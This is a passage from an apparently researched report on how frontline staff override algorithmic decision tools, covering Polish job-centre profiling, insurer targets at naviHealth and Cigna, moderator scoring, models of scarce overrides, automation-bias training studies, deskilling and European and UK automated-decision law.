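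These pressures combined when the software wrongly put someone in the third profile. To move her to the second, the counsellor had to write a justification for the ministry to see. He might then have to meet her as often as once a week, whereas a person in the third profile might come in only twice a year. If she didn't find work, she could also lower the office's results. He could avoid all of this by leaving her in the third profile. One counsellor called it "a big plus" that she did not have to take care of people in the third profile. She believed that many of them did not want a job, so she may not have wanted to override the software.

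Blame is therefore only part of the explanation. A counsellor who didn't fear blame would still have had reasons not to change a third-profile result, just as a Spanish officer has a reason not to raise a VioGén score because doing so creates work for her colleagues.

### Changing the answers instead of the result

Counsellors could influence the profile without formally changing it, because they did not have to justify the answers they ticked in the software. They reworded confusing questions, steered the conversation and sometimes skipped a question when they thought they knew the answer. If a man said he would move abroad for work, but only for a good wage, the counsellor had to decide whether that counted as willingness to move.

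In HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), Jędrzej Niklas, a researcher on data and human rights, says that many clerks treated the computer as the decision-maker, others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and some fitted it to what the unemployed person wanted. The questionnaire leaked onto the internet, and according to Flaszyńska, some unemployed people gave answers that would put them in the third profile so that the job centre would lose interest in them.

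The counsellors' workarounds let them keep their discretion despite the software, but these workarounds could also harm people. Some counsellors made sure that homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever their score, which cut them off from most help. Clients could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked, so they could not object.

The workarounds also hid the questionnaire's gaps from the ministry. The ministry could have used a typed justification, such as "the list has no entry for homelessness", to improve the questionnaire. When a counsellor ticked "too much competition" instead, the record showed an ordinary answer and an accepted profile.

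Nobody can calculate what share of the counsellors' overrides were correct, because nobody defined a correct profile. The ministry adjusted the formula until about 60% of people fell into the second profile and 20% into each of the others. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues found that the designers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions and had used unreliable data. A low override rate for such a tool is worrying, but more overrides alone would not have fixed the tool.

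Poland abolished profiling in June 2019, a year after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against some of the rules. Job centres can still choose to use a modified version of the questionnaire, but the result no longer limits the help they can offer.

### A target at naviHealth

Managers at naviHealth, a company owned by the American insurer UnitedHealth Group, reportedly came close to telling staff to agree with the software a certain share of the time. The Polish ministry never gave counsellors such an instruction.

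naviHealth managed care after a hospital stay for people with Medicare Advantage, the private version of the US public insurance for older people. Its tool, nH Predict, compared a patient with past patients to estimate how many days she would need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. In November 2023 reporters at the health news site STAT described internal targets for the staff who managed these cases. They were to keep patients' stays within 3% of the tool's estimate, and later within 1%. Former employees said that people who missed the target risked losing their jobs. UnitedHealth replied that the tool was only a guide and that its medical directors made coverage decisions under Medicare's criteria.

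Suppose a case manager had 50 patients with an average estimated stay of 17 days, and her target was to keep their total stay within 1% of the estimated total. The estimates add up to 850 days, so she could exceed them by 8.5 days in all. One patient who recovered slowly and stayed nine days longer than estimated would exceed that allowance. She could then extend another patient's stay only by shortening someone else's or missing her target. Her right to override would be of little use under such a target, however much she knew about the patient.

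The evidence for these targets comes from press reports, not court findings. In November 2023, families of patients sued in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, alleging that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement to cut off care. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of their claims but let them argue that the company had broken its contracts with patients. Potter, a former insurance executive who is now a critic of the industry, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that the suit has also forced the company to turn over internal information. Neither the ruling nor the disclosure establishes that the targets existed in the form reported or that they changed anyone's care.

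The widely shared claim that the tool has a 90% error rate comes from the same lawsuit. According to the complaint, more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed, but only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Of 10,000 denials, that would be about 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980. As with Michigan's fraud findings, people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

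The best official evidence concerns denials rather than targets. A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The increase fits the claim that staff were under pressure, but a change in the insurer's rules or in the requests it received could also explain it.

### Bulk denials at Cigna

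Cigna, another American insurer, used a system called PxDx that compared the test or procedure on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. If the two were not on an approved list together, the system marked the claim for denial and a company doctor signed off. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. At that speed, all of them together took only about 100 hours:

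300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

If those figures are right, the doctors had formal authority to reject any denial but did not open the files, so they had no basis for an override. Cigna disputes this and says the system covers routine, low-cost procedures, speeds up payment to doctors and applies only after the patient has been treated. A wrong denial is less dangerous after treatment, though the patient may still get a bill.

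Patients sued in California in 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case go ahead. As in the UnitedHealth case, the judge decided only whether the claims were legally sound enough to continue, not how the doctors worked.

The two insurers' methods would have suppressed overrides in different ways. Cigna's doctors had no reason to doubt a claim they had not read, while a naviHealth case manager might have known the patient well and still had a reason to follow the estimate.

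### Content moderators and scores for agreement

Social media platforms use software to scan posts for violations. The software can remove a post automatically if its confidence score is high enough, and it sends many of the others to human moderators. Since 2020, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has ranked the posts awaiting review by how harmful they might be, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules. The software therefore influences which posts moderators see, in addition to making recommendations.

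Casey Newton's *The Trauma Floor* (2019), an investigation for The Verge, described how a contractor in Phoenix scored its Facebook moderators. Each week an auditor checked 50 or 60 of a moderator's roughly 1,500 decisions, chosen at random. Facebook's own staff then checked some of the auditor's decisions. The resulting accuracy score had a target of 95%. Moderators could ask the auditor to reverse a mark they disagreed with, and some confronted auditors in person to get points back.

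A weekly sample of 60 is too small for a 95% accuracy target. A moderator who is right exactly 95% of the time will average three errors per sample, which just meets the target. But in about 35% of weeks she will have four or more by chance and miss it. She can respond by disputing the marks or by choosing the answer she thinks the auditor would choose.

Scoring moderators on how often they agree with an auditor can discourage them from overriding automated flags. If auditors uphold 95% of flags, a moderator can meet any agreement target up to 95% by upholding every flag without reading the posts. If she reads a post carefully and correctly rejects a flag that the auditor upholds, she loses a point. When the auditor can also see the flag, a software error may mislead them both, and the moderator's wrong decision will be scored as correct.

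Auditors are useful because a platform needs moderators to apply the same rules to similar posts. The platform could keep that benefit by hiding both the flag and the moderator's decision from the auditor. It could also have a third person decide disputed cases, so the moderator doesn't have to persuade the person who marked her down.

User appeals catch some of the remaining errors. Platforms publish how many removed posts they restore, but many people never appeal, so those counts understate the mistakes. In January 2025, Meta said that one or two in every ten of its removals might have been wrong. By the time a platform restores a post, the audience may have lost interest. The correction also does little to improve future flags unless somebody reports it to the moderators and the team that maintains the software.

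Newton's 2019 account covers one contractor, so it is a weak guide to current targets. But scoring people by agreement creates the same difficulty whatever the exact numbers are.

### When to use a scarce override

Staff in several of these workplaces could make only a few overrides. A case manager might use up her allowance of days on one patient, and a counsellor could type only a limited number of justifications in a day. Workers with so few overrides have to decide which errors are worth correcting.

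In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) worked out the best way for a caseworker to use a limited number of overrides. In their model, the caseworker sees cases one at a time. She can tell how much good overriding the default would do in the current case, but not in later ones.

The simplest version has two cases and one override. Suppose that half of all cases offer no gain, because the default is already the best choice. The rest offer a gain of 2 or 10 with equal chance. If the caseworker saves her override for the second case, she can expect to gain:

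0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 3

Waiting is worth 3, so she should save the override if using it on the first case would gain 2, and use it if the gain would be 10. On the second case she has nothing left to wait for, so she should use it for any gain.

Following this rule, she uses the override on the first case a quarter of the time and otherwise waits:

0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 3 = 4.75

A caseworker who used her override at the first opportunity would gain 4.5 on average, while one with no limit on overrides would gain 6. Choosing carefully when to override therefore recovers only a small part of the gain lost to the limit.

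For longer series, let V(n, k) be the most she can expect to gain from n remaining cases with k overrides. She should override the current case when its gain is at least:

V(n − 1, k) − V(n − 1, k − 1)

The threshold is how much less she could expect to gain from the remaining cases if she had one fewer override. With three cases and one override, the threshold for the first case is 4.75, so she again passes up a gain of 2. With two overrides, the threshold falls to 6 − 4.75 = 1.25, so she should use one on the first case for a gain of 2.

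Two caseworkers with equally good judgement can treat the same error differently because one has more overrides left. The caseworker who lets it stand has noticed the error but is saving her override for a worse one, so she is not showing automation bias. A manager who looked only at the uncorrected error could easily mistake her decision for carelessness.

### Rare disasters and ordinary errors

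The main mathematical result of Pokharel and colleagues is that the size of the gains does not affect how often the worker should override. If every gain in the example were 100 times as large, waiting would be worth 300, and she would still pass over the smaller gain (200) and take the larger (1,000). Multiplying all gains by the same number also multiplies the value of waiting by that number, so the comparison between them stays the same. Adding the same amount to every household's benefit changes nothing either, because only the difference between households matters.

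When a caseworker should use her override depends on how much the gains from overriding vary between cases. She should be patient if most gains are modest but a few are enormous, but waiting is unlikely to bring anything much better if they are all fairly similar. In the researchers' simulations with two cases, a caseworker used her override on the first case about 32% of the time when large gains were fairly uncommon, and about 20% of the time when the gains included more extreme values.

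A short calculation shows when patience wins. Let ψ be the chance that the first case falls below her threshold. She uses the override on the first case with probability 1 − ψ. She reaches the second case with the override intact with probability ψ, and half of those cases offer a gain, so she uses it there with probability ψ/2. She is more likely to use it on the second case when:

ψ/2 > 1 − ψ, or ψ > 2/3

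In the example with gains of 2 and 10, ψ is 3/4. She uses the override on the first case 25% of the time and on the second 37.5% of the time.

Managers have reason to consider what kind of errors a tool makes before they limit overrides. Where a rare error can kill someone, a strict weekly limit is dangerous, because even a worker who overrides sparingly may have used her last override before an emergency occurs. Exempting emergencies from the limit would be safer.

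People who want overrides to be rare worry mainly that overrides will make things worse, and the model leaves this out. It assumes that the caseworker always knows what an override would achieve and never makes things worse, so limiting overrides can only do harm. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied made things worse when they overrode. Pokharel and colleagues suggest that a caseworker who can't judge the gain exactly should probably apply the same kind of threshold to the gain she expects. That works only if her expectations are about right, and an overconfident caseworker would use her overrides on hunches.

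The word "gain" also hides a moral choice. By default, the model gives a scarce place to the household in greatest need, and an override gives it to a household that would benefit more. The Polish manager who wanted staff to pick raisins could make a similar argument, although his bonus depended on who would find work, not on who would benefit most from help. Someone who thinks the neediest should come first would count many of the model's good overrides as mistakes.

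### Homeless placements in St. Louis

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, Missouri, between 2008 and 2014. Caseworkers there had no scoring tool and used their own judgement to place households in either emergency shelter or transitional housing, which offers more stability but has few places.

The researchers trained a small decision tree to predict each household's usual placement from 34 facts about it, and treated any actual placement that differed from the prediction as a stand-in for an override. The caseworkers never saw these predictions, so the study shows how they departed from their own usual practice, and they might treat a computer's advice differently.

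Placements followed the available space. Caseworkers had 19% lower odds of sending a household to a shelter against the tree's prediction when about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week. Those odds were 16% higher when about six more than usual had left the shelters. Caseworkers also seemed more willing to move a household up to transitional housing after places opened there, though this could be due to chance.

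In the model, a free place makes an override easier and so lowers the threshold for using one. The researchers admit that the pattern also fits the simpler idea that caseworkers use their discretion differently when places are scarce. An even simpler explanation is that transitional housing was sometimes full. A caseworker who then sent a family to a shelter would appear to have overridden the prediction even though she had no choice. The researchers argue that their comparison allows for availability because it takes the predicted placement into account, but the prediction does not show whether a bed was free that day.

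The odds of an override also varied with the calendar. They were about 24% higher on Mondays than on other weekdays and about 24% lower at weekends. They were 41% lower in December than in October, when the federal budget year begins. The model predicts this early use of overrides when gains are fairly similar. But families who wait through the weekend may be in worse shape by Monday, and new budgets may change what caseworkers can offer in October. Pokharel and colleagues therefore call these results descriptive. The model would also need caseworkers to have a weekly or yearly allowance of overrides to explain the pattern, and there is no sign that anyone gave them one.

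### Which pressures matter most

Having to give a reason cannot by itself explain the tiny override rate in Poland. Supervisors in Allegheny County also had to document their reasons, yet they overrode the high-risk default for about a fifth of the children it covered. One difference is time, since child welfare teams in Douglas County spent about 12 minutes on each referral, more than twice as long as a Polish interview. Another is that moving someone out of the third profile gave the Polish counsellor more work, whereas dropping a referral saves a child welfare agency an investigation. The jobs and tools also differ in many other ways, so this comparison can only suggest possible explanations.

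A target for staying close to the AI's output is probably the most damaging incentive, because it penalizes good and bad overrides alike. Workload probably comes next, because it makes errors harder to notice and correct. A counsellor with only five minutes will find it harder to override the output, even if her manager welcomes disagreement. The effect of blame seems to depend on who reads the record of overrides and what they do with it. The evidence for this ranking is thin, since the naviHealth targets are known mainly from press reports and no one in Poland varied the pressures separately.

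An employment service could test the effects of workload and record-keeping rules together by randomly assigning its offices to four groups. Half of the offices would get enough extra staff to allow 15 minutes for each interview. Independently of staffing, half would require a written reason only for overrides, and the others would ask for one in a random sample of all decisions, including those where the counsellor agreed with the software.

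Detecting a change in the override rate would not be difficult. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 0.6% to 1.2%, a comparison needs about 3,900 interviews on each side:

7.84 × (0.006 × 0.994 + 0.012 × 0.988) / 0.006² ≈ 3,900

The figure 7.84 is the standard multiplier for that chance of success and a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of interviews actually needed would be several times higher, because counsellors in the same office tend to behave alike, but a national service conducts far more than that.

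It would take more work to find out whether the extra overrides were correct. Even at the higher rate, 3,900 interviews would produce only about 47 overrides, and the estimated share that were correct would have a margin of error of around 14 percentage points. The service would also need a standard for the right decision, which the Polish ministry never had. It could have experienced counsellors re-interview a random sample of people for an hour each, without seeing the first result. Their notes would show whether the first counsellor had corrected an error, missed one or quietly changed an answer to get the profile she wanted.

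An insurer could test targets more directly by removing them for a random half of its case managers and having independent doctors review the stays in both groups. If stays without targets differed more from the tool's estimates but the doctors judged the decisions no better, the targets had been preventing overrides that did little good. If patients left too early under the targets but not without them, the insurer would know that its staff had already been able to recognize the tool's errors.

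## Whether training helps staff contradict a wrong output

Removing a target for how often staff agree with the software helps only if they can tell when it is wrong. Organizations usually try to teach them this, sometimes with only an hour of online training, which left one West Midlands police sergeant confused. They can tell staff that the system makes mistakes, let them experience mistakes in practice, teach them to form a judgement before they see the output, or have them rehearse challenging a superior or a system.

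Research on this began with cockpit automation. In the 1990s the American psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft. In one experiment, which Skitka described in *Automation*, a report to NASA, 80 students faced 100 events, such as a gauge moving into the red. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and gave instructions, and half had only their instruments. The aid did not announce six of the events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of those on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid gave wrong instructions for another six events, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, although they knew that the gauges were always right.

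The students still gave more correct responses overall with the aid, up from about 84 to 89. The aid handled 88 events correctly, so the students using it were about as accurate as the aid alone.

### Telling people that the system can err

Those students already knew that the aid could fail. They guessed that about 82% of its instructions were right, when 94% were. A general warning is unlikely to help people who already distrust a system more than they should and still follow its mistakes.

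More specific training worked better in a second experiment, with 144 students. Those told they could check the aid against the gauges followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong instructions. Those told they must check followed 3.31, a difference that could be due to chance. A third group, who were also taught about automation bias, the errors it causes and how to prevent them, followed 2.59. That is a clear improvement, but they still followed 43% of the wrong instructions and were no better at noticing events the aid had missed. Adding the word "verify" to each instruction had no effect, and neither did adding a second crew member.

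*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result suggests that training can reduce the bias but not eliminate it.

A recent trial in Pakistan tested physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases in the summer of 2025, and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group 84.9%, a gap of 14 points after adjustment.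 If the whole gap came from the three spoiled cases, the physicians lost about 28 points on each of them:

14 / (3/6) = 28

The trial can't show whether the training helped, because everyone had received it, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a companion trial with 60 physicians, also trained everyone first. Some of the 14-point difference may reflect missing help instead of automation bias, because the control group got correct advice. A physician who rejected every planted error would still have lacked that help. A third group with no advice would have separated the two effects.

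On-screen warnings have also had mixed results. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an online experiment with 400 people that tested a permanent disclaimer and two other ways of discouraging blind trust. Each made people less likely to accept wrong answers in at least some settings. But they generally didn't make people better at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, and some participants became more confident after a poor decision.

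For public officials, the best-known experiments are those the political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran in the Netherlands. They gave members of the public a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. People were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In a second experiment, people followed predictions of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, a pattern Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. A course that made everyone a little more sceptical would not fix this, because people would still question predictions about some teachers more than others.

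The researchers did not find the pattern when they repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants. By then the childcare benefits affair had become a national scandal, and they suggest that it had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, staff can learn something useful from a vivid case of harm. But the civil servants may have differed from the public before the scandal, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

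### Practising with a system that fails

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared warning people that an aid can fail with also letting them see it fail. In the study, 24 engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. All the students were warned that the aid could fail and told to cross-check it. During training, half of them also saw it miss two out of ten faults.

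In the test that followed, the aid caught nine faults and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail. The first group learned from that failure, and when the aid missed another fault later, the two groups did about equally well (22% and 18% overlooked it).

The lesson did not carry over to other kinds of error. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, whichever training they had received. An earlier experiment found the reverse. Students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful for missed faults. Similarly, a benefits clerk who has practised on frauds that the software missed may be no better at spotting a false accusation. The researchers could use results from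 only 23 students.

Practice with a tool that is nearly always right may teach people to trust it too much. In the mammogram experiment with 27 radiologists, the system's first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to Sánchez, inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Years of ordinary work did not make very experienced radiologists immune, as their accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The simulated system erred far more often than real products do, so the drop in a clinic may be different.

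An employer who wants staff to experience errors will therefore probably have to plant some. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations for clinicians that include deliberately wrong AI advice. This sensibly extends Bahner's finding, as long as the exercises include each kind of error the tool makes.

### Deciding before seeing the output

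A person who has already formed a view can compare the output with it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether it matters if physicians form a view before seeing the output. They gave 70 US physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up for joint diagnosis. One group answered before consulting the software, while the other saw its analysis first. In both groups, the software then set out where its opinion and the physician's agreed and differed.

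Physicians who answered before seeing the software's opinion scored 75%, then 82% after seeing it. Those who saw the opinion first scored 85%. The three-point gap could be due to chance, but the group that saw the opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

The trial is weak evidence against deciding first. The software alone scored close to 90%, so following it was usually wise. Deciding first should help most when the output is wrong, but the researchers did not plant any errors and the trial was not designed to test that case.

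When physicians in the trial answered first, the software received their answers before it produced its own list of diagnoses, which was supposed to be independent. In a sample of these cases, the software's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the software went first. An organization that wants an independent second opinion has to withhold the physician's answer from the software until the software has given its own.

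People can also become attached to their first answer. The child welfare teams in Douglas County discussed each referral before looking at the score, and when the score differed from their view, they mostly looked for faults in it. Deciding first may protect against automation bias but make it easier to dismiss good advice. It probably suits work where staff know important facts that the software lacks.

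### Why explanations often fail

Many designers hope that training will matter less if the software explains itself. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states, who diagnosed patients from written cases. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), the researchers randomly assigned each clinician to see AI predictions with or without explanations. Some predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased.

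Ordinary AI predictions with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, but biased predictions without explanations lowered it by 11.3 points. Biased predictions with explanations still lowered it by 9.1 points, according to MDedge, so the explanations recovered at most a fifth of the loss, even though they revealed the fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians answered a web survey and may be more careful with real patients.

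An explanation like this helps only if the clinician knows which features should matter and stops to compare them with the highlighted ones. Sánchez adds that many explanations are approximations produced after the prediction and may not match how the model reached it.

Later work supports Green's point that explanations can increase trust in wrong outputs. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only an overall recommendation, while others also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of data.

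| | Overall advice only | With explanations and separate advice |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Right decisions overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The extra information made people follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Their results improved only because most of the advice was right. If these rates stayed the same for a less accurate tool, the benefit would disappear once it was wrong in more than about 53% of cases:

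9.6 / (9.6 + 8.4) ≈ 53%

Someone who accepted every output would have been right 75% of the time, more often than either group. Across all versions of the advice, participants overrode 30.5% of outputs, but only about 32% of those overrides (9.7% of all outputs) were of wrong outputs.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* summarizes an experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on a language model's answers, both right and wrong, but people relied less on wrong answers that came with sources or contained visible inconsistencies. Sources let people check an answer against something outside the model. A caseworker might likewise find a link to the payslip behind a fraud flag more useful than a paragraph about why the claim looks suspicious.

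### Rehearsing a challenge

A person who notices an error may still have to contradict someone senior. Airlines developed crew resource management, which is training in communication and teamwork, after accidents in which junior crew members had seen a danger but failed to stop the captain. In December 1978, a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem, until the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. Investigators blamed the captain for not responding to the crew's remarks about fuel, and found that the other crew members had either not understood the danger or not communicated their concern successfully.

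Under the two-challenge rule, a co-pilot who gets no adequate response to two challenges takes over the controls. Crews practise making these challenges in a simulator, but the rule also gives the co-pilot the authority to act on them. The captain knows that ignoring a second challenge means losing the controls, and the co-pilot knows that the airline will support her if she takes over.

In 2001, Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 accounts of crew resource management training and found that participants generally liked it, learned from it and changed how they behaved. The review could not establish that the training made flying safer. Skitka's two-person crews, who had no such training, did not catch more errors than individuals working alone, which suggests that adding a colleague is not enough.

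Hospitals have adopted a weaker version of the two-challenge rule. In TeamSTEPPS, an American training programme for medical teams, a nurse raises a concern twice and then takes it to a supervisor or further up the chain of command, but she usually can't take over the operation. In a randomized trial published in 2016, Raemer and colleagues gave practising anaesthetists a workshop on speaking up, followed by a simulated operation. These anaesthetists were no more likely to challenge colleagues' mistakes than a control group that had not yet taken the workshop. Participants said the obstacles included doubt about the problem and fear of repercussions.

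The two-challenge rule could transfer to AI outputs if the second challenge had an effect. For example, a caseworker in a benefits office could suspend a debt by objecting twice in writing, and the suspension would last until a named official outside the programme had reviewed the file. Colleen Taylor was already willing to speak up about Robodebt, but none of her challenges stopped a debt.

The comparison with aviation has limits. A captain and co-pilot both want errors found because they can see the same instruments and would die in the same crash, but a manager who needs savings from a fraud system may not want its errors found. Airlines can also tolerate a few mistaken takeovers because errors in flight can be deadly, whereas an office that suspended every disputed case might leave people waiting for money. Suspending only penalties and cuts while letting payments continue would avoid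 most of that harm.

### Losing the skill to notice errors

Training may also wear off if staff seldom decide anything without AI help. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared 1,443 examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

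Sánchez regards this as an early warning, not proof. The study had no control group, so a change in patients or the season could explain some of the fall. The doctors may also have kept their skill but concentrated less because they had grown used to a prompt that was now missing.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and counted those in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

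| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the tool, and neither group did significantly worse after losing it. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work. Any loss of skill may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI, but that would not help a hospital that intends to keep using it.

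The Norwegian study can't rule out a real loss, either. For experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, which includes a drop nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even reports that doctors who learned with AI did better later, but it included only six doctors.

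Detecting growths unaided also differs somewhat from noticing that an AI tool has missed one. Sánchez describes a study closer to the second task, in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the typical reader detected 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The same readers worked under both conditions, so they still had the skill but used it less when the AI gave no prompt for a cancer.

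There is much less evidence of this kind about office work. In Allegheny County, workers who had started after the tool arrived coped with its fault about as well as senior colleagues, but this finding covers only the tool's first years of use. An agency could have staff decide a random sample of cases without the software each month. This would keep them in practice and show whether their unaided decisions were getting worse.

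### What training can do without changes in incentives

Staff correct an error only if they notice it and then act on it. Suppose they notice 30% of wrong outputs and act on half of those, so they correct 15%. Training that raises the first figure to 50% would raise corrections to 25%. Removing penalties, so that they act on 90% of the errors they notice, would achieve slightly more even without training:

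0.3 × 0.9 = 27%

Doing both would raise it to 45%. The better investment depends on which figure is lower. In the Polish job centres, a third of the employees surveyed usually or always left a profile unchanged when it seemed wrong to them, and a course on spotting errors would have done little to get those profiles corrected.

Better incentives alone are not enough either. Skitka's students followed most of the wrong instructions even though they had no bonus to lose or manager to fear. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried making airline pilots accountable for their performance in a simulator, with no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. A manager can't count on creating that feeling by telling staff they are responsible.

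Training is most promising where staff can check an output quickly and are free to act on what they find. It can leave them worse off if they have neither the time nor the authority to do so. For example, if a counsellor with five minutes for each interview misses an error, her manager can use her training as a reason to blame her.

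## Whether law can give frontline staff real authority

A caseworker can do little with her training if her employer gives her no time or authority to act on it. Lawmakers have tried to make employers provide both. Data protection law restricts decisions made without real human involvement, so an organization that wants to avoid the restriction needs a reviewer who really takes part in the decision. The EU's AI Act directly requires organizations to give overseers authority.

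### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The legal restriction on solely automated decisions goes back to a French law of 1978, according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026). In the EU, the restriction is now in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 covers decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a benefit or a loan. An organization may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorizes them, or the person has explicitly consented. When the organization relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision.

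The rule's reach depends largely on the word "solely". Green warned that an organization could try to avoid the rule by using a clerk who only clicks "approve". European regulators wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review".

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), closed a related gap in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA reported negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. Accepting that argument would have left her without an explanation, because a lender generally doesn't know how a score works.

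The court ruled that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on a German court's finding that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The score counted as the decision even though a bank employee might have had formal authority to lend anyway.

The ruling gives the borrower rights against SCHUFA but gives the bank employee no new power. Its reasoning also applies to only some frontline work, because the court was worried about a gap in legal protection when one company calculates a score and another uses it to decide. That gap doesn't arise in a job centre that calculates its own profiles. A dispute there would be about whether the counsellor had a meaningful part in the decision.

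In a 2025 case, the court held that organizations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. Rijo reports that a company that wants to protect a trade secret must put its claim to a regulator or court rather than refuse to answer. The ruling could also help staff, since an agency that can explain a score to a claimant can explain it to a caseworker. The Dutch officials who reviewed high-scoring childcare files never received an explanation of the scores.

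### Britain's Articles 22A to 22D

Britain kept the distinction but dropped most of the prohibition when Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in UK law on 5 February 2026. Organizations may now let software make significant decisions about people if they inform the person affected, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

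This gives a British employer less reason to keep a caseworker in the process. The employer can let the software decide and bring in a person only when somebody objects. Few people may object. According to the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

The *Data Protection Act 2018* sets parallel rules for police forces. A force may skip the safeguards for certain reasons, such as protecting an investigation, if it reconsiders the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. A minister may also make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, about what counts as meaningful involvement, so the legal test could become looser or stricter without a new Act.

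The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, proposed tests for meaningful involvement in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where she can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
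- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

She should do this for every person before the decision takes effect, and the organization should record how she was involved. Spot checks aren't enough because they leave some people unreviewed. Designing the system or only entering the data doesn't count either, so the Polish counsellors could not have met the test just by choosing which answers to tick, although that was one of their main ways of influencing a profile.

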